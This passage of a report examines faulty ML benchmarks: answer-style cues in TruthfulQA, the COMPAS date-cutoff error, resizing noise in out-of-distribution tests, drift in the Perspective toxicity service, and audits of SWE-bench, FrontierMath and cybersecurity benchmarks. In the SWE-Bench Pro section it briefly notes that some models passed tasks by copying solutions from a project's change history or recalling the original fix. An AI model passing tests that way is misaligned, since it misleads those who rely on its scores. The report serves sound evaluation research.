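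Reuse can carry such a cue into another benchmark. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that a rule labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as made up would be right 93.3% of the time. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has 14,900 test items, including 10,000 copied from HaluEval QA with their original labels. On those 10,000 items, Namjoo and colleagues used their six measurements to distinguish made-up answers from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.971, without the question or the supporting text.

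### Removing the pairs that reveal the most

Namjoo and colleagues developed a program called Audit-Prune to reduce these cues. It scores each pair by how much the pair strengthens the overall pattern. For pair i and measurement f, let dᵢf be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, divided by the measurement's standard deviation. Let D_f be the average of this difference over all pairs, and w_f the weight that the classifier gives the measurement. The pair's score is:

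bᵢ = Σ |w_f| × |dᵢf|, counting only measurements where dᵢf and D_f have the same sign

Suppose that true answers usually contain more negations and more words, and that the classifier's weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for length. In one pair, the true answer has more negations (d = 2) but fewer words (d = −1). Only negation follows the overall pattern, so the score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In another pair, the true answer has fewer negations (d = −2) but more words (d = 1). Only length follows the pattern, so the score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The program will remove the first pair much sooner than the second, which is worth keeping because its negations run against the overall pattern.

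After each removal, the program retrains the classifier and recalculates every score. It stops removing pairs once AUC is 0.53 or lower, then restores any pair that doesn't push AUC back above 0.53. When the team skipped the recalculation and removed pairs in a fixed order based on their initial scores, AUC never fell below 0.583.

The final set has 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the program removed and later restored. On this set, the classifier has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. It uses only the six measurements, so other cues may remain. The program also changed the mix of topics, keeping 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. A model that is unusually prone to repeating superstitions may therefore score higher on the smaller test.

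Pruning mostly preserved model rankings. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full and pruned sets and found a rank correlation of 0.915. Some agreement is inevitable because every pair in the pruned set is also in the full one, so random sets of 476 pairs are a fairer comparison. These had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and about 8% of them agreed with it less well than the pruned set did. Pruning therefore changed the rankings little more than an ordinary reduction in size might. The result may not hold for leading models, because the largest of the 14 had about 14 billion parameters and several were versions of GPT-2 or similarly old.

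The cues had a clearer effect on classifiers that learned from the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style of a typical true one. For example, a false answer about detox diets begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", while the true answer plainly states that healthy organs remove toxins. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, using nine language models to turn the text into numbers.

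The Llama-3.2-3B classifier picked the true answer in 26.7% of the new pairs after training on all of TruthfulQA and in 45.0% after training on the pruned set, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on random sets of 476 pairs gave an average of 24.2%, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. Pruning significantly raised accuracy on the new pairs for five of the nine classifiers, but it made no significant difference for any of them on another 131 pairs written without attention to style.

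### Was the fault in the data or in its use?

Some of the faults would never have affected a score if everyone had kept the 2021 scoring rule, in which the model rates each option separately.

| Feature of the data | Options rated separately | Options shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings of one false belief | The model can't compare them | The correct answer can stand out |
| Correct answers listed first | No effect | Rewards a preference for early positions |
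| More negation in true answers | Can reward a tendency toward denial | Can reward a tendency toward denial |

The varied wordings were a sensible choice for judging free answers, and the order of the list was harmless while no model saw it. Both became faults when users kept the data but changed how it was presented. Readers can't tell from the name "MC1" which presentation a study used, so anyone who reuses old MC1 scores, such as those for 150 models archived in AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, needs to check.

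Neither shuffling nor a return to separate ratings would remove the imbalance in negation, because it is in the data. How much it matters depends on how the benchmark is used. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had not trained on its items or seen examples from it in their prompts. A classifier trained on its answers can learn that denials are usually true, whereas a model new to the questions would benefit from the imbalance only if it already tended toward denial.

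## What errors enter through copied preprocessing and outside scoring services?

Anyone who reads TruthfulQA's answer options can find the clues in them. Preprocessing errors are harder to spot, because researchers often download a finished file without examining the steps that produced it. The owner of an outside scoring service can also change the scoring model without telling users.

### A cutoff that applied to only some defendants

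COMPAS is a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 11,000 defendants screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later arrest records. It concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed this using different measures. ProPublica also published its data, which became one of the most widely used datasets in algorithmic fairness research.

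Many of these studies use a file of 7,214 defendants that ProPublica prepared to show who reoffended within two years, as measured by whether police arrested them again. The arrest records ended around April 1, 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone screened after April 1, 2014. ProPublica should have excluded those people, but it kept anyone whose records covered at least two years or who had reoffended within two years. The second condition let in people screened after April 1, 2014 if they had reoffended.

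An example with six invented defendants illustrates the effect. It assumes that none of them was in custody after screening, because ProPublica subtracted time in custody from the two years.

| Defendant | Screened | Reoffended by April 2016? | ProPublica's rule | Same cutoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2013 | No | Keep | Keep |
| B | June 2013 | Yes, after 8 months | Keep | Keep |
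| C | January 2014 | No | Keep | Keep |
| D | September 2014 | No | Drop | Drop |
| E | October 2014 | Yes, after 5 months | Keep | Drop |
| F | November 2014 | No | Drop | Drop |

One of the three early defendants reoffended, and so did one of the three late ones. ProPublica's rule keeps A, B, C and E, which gives a reoffending rate of 50%. A consistent cutoff keeps A, B and C, which gives 33%.

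Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the number of defendants by screening date. Screening dates for defendants who had not reoffended stopped at April 1, 2014, as they should, but dates for those who had reoffended continued to the end of December. Removing the 998 people screened after the April cutoff lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216).

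Two checks support the lower figure. Moving the cutoff back to mid-January 2014, to allow for time in custody, gave 36.3%. A survival analysis, which can include people whose records cover less than two years, gave 34% for the 10,331 defendants from whom ProPublica compiled the file.

### Which fairness findings change

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed partly about which measure matters. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and checked how COMPAS had labeled them, while Northpointe grouped them by label and checked how many reoffended. The table gives both measures, calculated from Barenstein's counts. As in ProPublica's analysis, "high-risk" includes medium scores.

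| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| Labeled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Labeled low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Reoffended, among those labeled high-risk | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
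| Reoffended, among those labeled low-risk | 35.0% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The error could not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The error added only people who had reoffended, and the comparison excludes them.

The faulty rule could have affected the third row, which covers people who reoffended. That row barely changed because the 998 extra people had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders (62% were labeled high-risk, compared with 63%). The rule didn't guarantee this similarity, so the same mistake in another dataset could distort the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk.

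The correction did change Northpointe's measures. Among all defendants in the file, the share of high-risk labels that turned out wrong rose from 39% to 48%. The racial gap in the fourth row also widened, from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points. On a standard test, the original gap was borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05), and the corrected gap is clearly significant (p ≈ 0.008). This somewhat weakens the claim that a high-risk label means the same thing for both groups, although Northpointe had used the faulty file in its own defense without noticing the problem.

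The error matters more for anyone who trains a new model on the file. A model that fits these labels well will overestimate the average risk of reoffending by about nine percentage points. If its inputs include the screening date, it can also learn to predict that everyone screened after April 1, 2014 reoffended. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, lists this false link between date and outcome as a data leak in ProPublica's official release.

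Researchers have kept using the file. *Exploring Equality* (2025) describes a dataset of 7,214 defendants, the size of the uncorrected version. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) applied ProPublica's filters, kept 5,278 Black and white defendants, and reports that 47.1% of the defendants in its evaluation data reoffended. In Barenstein's counts, the combined rate for these two groups is 46.6% before the correction and 37.7% after it, so this study probably used the uncorrected labels too. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) took the data from a shared software package for reproducibility. This helps different studies use the same version but doesn't show that the version is right.

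The corrected file still contains other choices inherited from ProPublica. ProPublica calculated each person's age as of April 2016 rather than at screening, which makes defendants look roughly one to three years too old. It also dropped the 756 people with the highest ID numbers for no clear reason. Barenstein left them out too, so that the two versions would differ only in the cutoff. ProPublica also found that it had matched 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases to the wrong criminal records.

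### Images that a resizing error gave away

A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to any image, even a picture of something else. Researchers therefore build detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, which could help prevent mistakes in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. In a common test, a detector trains on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. It must then distinguish new CIFAR-10 images from images in other collections. AUC measures how reliably the detector rates the outside images as stranger than the CIFAR-10 images.

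Two popular outside collections were LSUN, which consists mainly of scenes such as bedrooms, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object. Their images are much larger than CIFAR-10's, so researchers have to shrink them first. Many used copies that an earlier team had shrunk and released. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a new detector, reported that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in these copies. A detector could therefore flag the images because of the noise, without recognizing that a bedroom is not one of CIFAR-10's animals or vehicles.

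They tested this with a score that ignores what an image shows and measures only how much neighboring pixels differ. For an image x, the total variation is:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs of neighboring pixels i and j

The strangeness score is the distance between TV(x) and the average for the training images. Suppose a smooth row of four pixels has brightness values of 10, 12, 14 and 16. Its total variation, the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels, is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If noise changes the values to 10, 16, 9 and 17, the total rises to 36 + 49 + 64 = 149. When most training rows have totals near 12, the noisy row gets a high strangeness score regardless of what the picture shows.

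Tack and colleagues then made new copies of both collections with a correct resizing function. The table compares AUC on the old and new copies for the smoothness score and four neural-network detectors trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels. The two rotation detectors learn by predicting how an image was rotated, and one also predicts how it was shifted.

| Detector | LSUN, original copy | LSUN, repaired copy | ImageNet, original copy | ImageNet, repaired copy |
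|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.905 | 0.528 |
| Rotation | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.928 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| GOAD | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.833 |
| CSI | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |

The smoothness score beat three of the four neural networks on the original LSUN copy, but did about as well as guessing on the repaired copies. The neural networks lost 7 to 12 points on LSUN and 4 to 9 on ImageNet, so part of their earlier success probably came from the noise.

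We can't attribute the whole drop to resizing, because the repaired copies also contain a new selection of images. The new ImageNet set, for example, leaves out ambulances and three other classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The smoothness score is clearer evidence of the fault because it doesn't identify the objects in an image.

The repair also changed CSI's measured advantage. Among the detectors in the table, its lead over the next best on LSUN grew from 4.7 to 8.7 points. But in a separate test of classifiers trained with class labels, its lead over the strongest earlier method shrank from 3.5 to 0.5 points on LSUN and from 4.8 to 1.9 on ImageNet. A flawed test can therefore make a new method look better or worse than it is.

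Correct resizing doesn't remove every shortcut. The smoothness score also reached 0.859 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, without any reported resizing fault. These images probably differ from CIFAR-10 in texture as well as subject. CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but different classes, is a harder test, because the smoothness score was only 0.521 there. CSI scored 0.998 on SVHN and 0.892 on CIFAR-100, and the lower figure is better evidence that it can recognize unfamiliar content.

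### A scoring service that changed between papers

RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, tests how often language models produce toxic text. It uses Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. RealToxicityPrompts took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. In the standard test, a model continues each prompt 25 times and Perspective scores the results. Text scoring above 0.5 counts as toxic.

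Perspective therefore determines which prompts and outputs count as toxic. Jigsaw retrained it over the years, announced only some of the changes and gave users no way to call an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring the dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

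Many of the changes look like improvements, but even a more accurate service produces scores that cannot be compared directly with the old ones. The 2020 version gave "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a score of 0.84, which fell to 0.11 in 2023. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club whose name contains an English word with a sexual meaning, fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

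Suppose a 2021 paper reports a toxicity score of 0.40 for method A. In 2023, another team measures 0.30 for its own method B and copies the 0.40 from the earlier paper. Method B appears to have cut toxicity by a quarter. If the 2023 version of the scoring service would give A's stored outputs 0.28, B is slightly worse than A.

Pozzobon and colleagues found this weakness in a published comparison. The 2022 paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, took its baseline results from a 2021 paper. The main measure was the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. When Pozzobon's team rescored the outputs only months after publication, UDDIA's result fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than in the original comparison.

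The same problem affected *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, which adds new models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models in April 2023, about six months after its release. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, since a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its toxicity score fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, because many models had nearly identical scores. The least toxic models hardly changed rank, so the ranking was more reliable for the safest models than for those further down.

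Rescoring only the outputs introduces another error. Studies usually report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts, using the labels from 2020. Those labels still put the sentence about arthropods in the toxic group, though it is unlikely to provoke abuse. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially in the toxic group.

Even scores from the same day may not be comparable, because HELM changed the scoring rule. It generates five continuations per prompt instead of 25. It counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that repeats the same insult five times gets 20% rather than 100%. It also uses Perspective's score for the first passage the service picks out, while the original test uses the score for the whole text.

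### What Perspective's closure means for benchmarks

Google is shutting down Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Sixty-one used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter training data. Using it for both can compound its errors. For example, Perspective too often flags African-American English as toxic, so a filter based on it removes too much of that dialect from the training data. If researchers then use Perspective to evaluate the trained model, they can't tell from its scores what the filter wrongly removed.

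After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to test new models on benchmarks that depend on it. The published scores will remain, but researchers won't be able to verify them. They also won't be able to rescore all available outputs before comparing methods, which was the main remedy Pozzobon and colleagues proposed.

To preserve what Perspective scores they could, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through the service between May and August 2026 and obtained scores for 5.9 million texts. They recorded the time of each query because Perspective has no public version number. Researchers can use this archive to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on the same texts, but they can't use it to get Perspective scores for new models' outputs.

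The available replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service offers its latest model under a name that stays the same when the model changes, so scores could drift in the same way. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight classifier such as Llama Guard, but they must also save the instructions in its prompt, which partly determine what it counts as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with clearly stated versions.

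A new classifier will also start a new series of scores, because a toxicity rate of 10% under Llama Guard may not mean the same as 10% under Perspective. To compare old models with new ones, researchers will have to score both sets of outputs with the same classifier. They can do this for HELM and other studies that released their models' outputs. Where a paper published only scores, they would have to rerun the old model, if it is still available.

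## What do audits of whole benchmarks find, and how reliable are they?

People found most of the faults described so far by examining a single file, rule or service. An audit checks a whole benchmark, item by item or step by step. Several recent audits cover capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model does difficult work such as programming or mathematics. These scores matter for safety because developers use them in release decisions, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models whose abilities could cause severe harm. A benchmark can make a model look too weak to be dangerous by rejecting correct answers, or more capable than it is by accepting wrong ones.

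### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from a public project in which someone reported a problem and a programmer fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

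These tests are an inherited scoring rule. Programmers wrote them to check one fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge any fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

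In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library, but the description mentions only one of them. The other seven tasks have miscellaneous faults.

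The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because models usually pass tasks whose tests are too lenient, so selecting tasks that o3 often failed was unlikely to find them.

A model that failed all 82 tasks and solved every other one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which suggests that the benchmark had almost no room left to measure progress. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Contamination and strict tests therefore make each other worse, because a model that has memorized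 the original fix can supply the hidden names, while a better programmer without that memory fails.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks but builds them in the same way, from the history of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit had four steps:

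1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes supplies a detail that the instructions omit.
3. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This route classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
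4. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. This route classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests lenient enough to accept an incomplete fix. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

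Models can pass broken tasks. The top model's pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these. The other 36 or more need another explanation, such as a lucky guess about a missing requirement or knowledge of the original fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

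The main weakness of the 30% estimate is that nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. The reviews show that most flags were justified, but not how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### Errors in a benchmark written by experts

Tasks written specially for a benchmark can have high error rates too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's original problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected set has 338 problems. Systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, so nearly all the faulty problems were repairable.

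Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction and the order of the models stayed much the same. Scores would be expected to rise if some of the old reference answers were wrong, because models that solved those problems correctly had received no credit. Scores from before the update are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

### Faults at each stage of cybersecurity benchmarks

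The SWE-bench audits looked for bad tasks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) instead followed eight cybersecurity benchmarks through every stage from data to final average. They tested ten models on 48,662 questions. For each benchmark, they compared the documented procedure with the one in the released code. Where possible, they then changed one setting and measured the effect.

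Some settings, such as the rule for extracting an answer, apply after the model has finished. For these, the team rescored the same stored outputs, so any change in the score came from the setting alone. Changing the prompt or length limit required new outputs.

The team examined nine settings in each benchmark, 72 in all. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of them. Any of the 44 can be a hidden assumption if the score depends on it. The table shows some of the largest effects.

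| Stage | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | CyberMetric's answer template contains a placeholder that confuses some models | Four of ten models affected, one by 90.9 points relative to similar models |
| Generation | RedSage-Bench cuts off the output at the first line break | Qwen3.6 gains 85.9 points when the rule is removed and it has room to finish |
| Generation | SecEval allows an output of only five tokens | GPT-5.4 scores 0.3%, or 81.4% with 16 tokens |
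| Extraction | RedSage-Bench reports several matching rules without choosing one | Primus-Merged scores 0.3% under one rule and 80.0% under another |
| Scoring | CTI-Bench leaves unreadable answers out of the total | Gemma-4 scores 100% on one task, or 0.2% if every question counts |

Some of these rules probably worked well for older models. Stopping at a line break is harmless when a model immediately replies with a letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the rule cut it off before it answered. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the service that hosts the model rejects requests for fewer than 16 tokens. The 0.3% came from error messages that happened to contain the right letter.

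Gemma-4 received a perfect score because the scoring script could read only two of its 1,000 outputs, both were correct, and the script divided by two rather than 1,000.

Documentation and code also differed. CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but its script in effect always picks the most likely next word. For Primus-Merged, this difference changed the marks on 274 of 500 questions and the score by 40 points.

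Many of these extreme cases would alert a careful reader, since a leading model shouldn't score 0.3%. The typical effect can be much smaller. The choice of extraction rule affected eight of the ten models, but the median difference was 1.3 points. An error of that size is harder to notice but can still matter in a close comparison.

Scores can also differ without either scoring method being wrong. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when it extracted a letter from the model's written answer. Qwen3.6 scored higher with written answers, 85.9% against 59.2%. Berriche and colleagues regard neither method as generally better. Their standardized procedure uses a language model to extract and judge answers. A second model agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts, which is reassuring, although both models could make the same mistake.

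### Using models' answers to find suspect questions

Experts can't read every question in every benchmark. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Sang Truong, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues use statistics to choose which questions experts should read. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, as people also implicitly assume when they summarize a model's performance with an average score.

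Let θ be a model's ability, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a correct answer, pᵢ(θ), should rise with ability. If ability is the only thing that links a model's answers to different questions, then for any two questions i and j:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(pᵢ(θ), pⱼ(θ)) ≥ 0

The covariance can't be negative because both probabilities rise with θ. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to do better on the others. If they do worse, the question may have a wrong reference answer or misleading wording.

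The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the right and wrong marks of many models on every question.
2. Calculate statistics for each question, such as the correlation between a correct answer to it and the score on the rest of the benchmark.
3. Flag questions whose statistics fall outside the range that a single ability would produce.
4. Have experts review the flagged questions, with an optional first pass by a language model.

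An invented example with five models shows what the correlation detects.

| Model | Score on the other questions | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| B | 80% | Right | Wrong |
| C | 60% | Right | Right |
| D | 40% | Wrong | Right |
| E | 30% | Wrong | Right |
| Correlation with the other questions | – | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The strongest models failed question 2, so an expert should check whether its reference answer is wrong. Counting correct answers would not distinguish the two questions, because three models got each one right. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged for expert review had a problem.

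The method can't detect a fault that affects every model equally. If a coding test rejects all solutions, every model gets zero, so the scores don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. The same happens if the answer key is wrong and every model gives the key's answer. The method can also flag a sound question that measures a different skill from the rest. This particularly matters for safety benchmarks, because a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

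Berriche and colleagues tried a simpler signal, flagging the 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), but found that 653 flags were false alarms. Replacing every flagged answer with the models' most common answer would have corrupted far more correct labels than it fixed. The 23.8% applies only to questions on which the models disagreed with the reference answer, so it is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

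### Using AI agents to read the data and code

A faulty coding test may reveal itself only to someone who reads it alongside the instructions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave this job to AI agents. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), works as follows:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's instructions, tests, reference solution and software environment are.
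2. An auditor agent reads these files. In static mode, it sees only the task materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of models' attempts and the test results.
3. The auditor assigns each problem to the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. A missing program is an environment problem, for example, and a wrong reference answer is an evaluation problem.
4. It rates the severity, cites the files that support its finding and suggests a repair.

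To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving five experienced developers only the instructions and judges whether most could reliably write a passing solution. A task with no issue can still be very hard, if the instructions make its requirements clear. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer can fill with deliberate work, although some would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. A major issue is one that no amount of expertise can overcome, or a test that checks for something other than what the instructions ask.

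Wang and colleagues ran static mode, which flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major issues, at 42.2%, compared with 14.1% for coding and 13.2% for mathematics. About half of the issues in the safety group concerned evaluation, where unreliable model judges and incomplete grading criteria are common.

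The safety figure needs some caution because the group includes BenchmarkCards, which documents other benchmarks, and BenchRisk, which rates their risks. Neither is an ordinary set of test questions, yet ABA reported major issues in 223 of their 227 "tasks". Without them, the rate of major issues in the safety group would still be just under 40%. The rate varies widely between benchmarks, from 6 of 200 tasks in SAGE-Eval to 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT.

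To measure how many real faults ABA misses, the team compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had made independently. ABA's trajectory mode fully identified 14 of the 21 faults and at least partly identified 17. To measure false alarms, reviewers checked 56 major issues reported by static mode by hand, and fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. These issues came from 12 benchmarks that developers cite when they release models, so static mode's accuracy for the safety group as a whole is less certain.

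### Why two audits of SWE-Bench Pro differ

ABA and OpenAI both audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with quite different results.

| Audit | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, major issues | 85 | 11.6% |
| ABA, minor issues only | 142 | 19.4% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

ABA's known error rates don't explain the gap between its count of major issues and OpenAI's totals. If 73% of the 85 major issues are real and ABA finds two-thirds of all real ones, the true number is about 85 × 0.73 / 0.667, or 93. The estimate is rough because both rates come from other tasks and the second comes from trajectory mode, but it suggests that false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

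The audits also used different evidence. ABA's figures come from static mode, whereas OpenAI's filter and agents examined models' attempts, which can reveal that tests reject a reasonable solution. In a comparison on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks found to have major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. An increase of that size would raise ABA's figure for SWE-Bench Pro to about 20%, still well below OpenAI's lower figure.

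Different definitions of a fault probably explain much of the remaining difference. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests enforce a detail that the instructions omit and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. ABA may call the same omission minor if a determined developer could overcome it. ABA found major or minor issues in 227 tasks, or 31%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

That match may be partly a coincidence. For SWE-bench Verified, ABA's static mode found 57 tasks with issues, 21 major and 36 minor, while OpenAI's engineers had found 82 faulty tasks after examining only 138 of the 500. Two audits can also reach similar totals by flagging different tasks. Even ABA's two modes often disagree. On average, static mode rated as major only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. There is strong evidence that SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty tasks, but a figure such as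 12% or 30% means little without the definition of "faulty" used to produce it.

### When the audit has faults of its own

An audit is also software, and it can fail without any visible sign. Li and colleagues, who discovered the problem with TruthfulQA's option order, documented the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They edited each question in three ways. One edit changed only the format, another changed the wording but not the meaning, and the third changed a detail that the benchmark is supposed to be about. They then measured how much each kind of edit changed a model's score:

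ratio = change from the third edit / max(change from format, change from wording, 0.01)

A high ratio suggests that scores respond to the substance of a question more than to its surface. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. Several faults produced believable but wrong results:

- On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, one of the format edits never reached the model. An earlier check had found almost no such failures because it examined a different part of the code from the one that wrote the model's prompts.
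- The answer extractor could read only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. A format edit could change the score just by making answers easier or harder to read.
- On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as correct. Mistral-7B's score of 99% looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype.

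The team introduced another fault while repairing the first. For ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognize hateful text, their new scoring code compared the probabilities of two possible replies. But it requested only the 50 most likely next tokens, which usually included neither reply. The code then chose the more common label by default, so edits to format and wording had exactly zero effect. The third edit still appeared to change the score by 0.2, because it changed the labels. The formula turns these figures into a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20, which is higher than the 13.0 and 8.3 that the final version of the audit gave for TruthfulQA. The faulty scorer would therefore have produced the more impressive result without using the model's answers. The team noticed the fault only when they inspected the stored probabilities.

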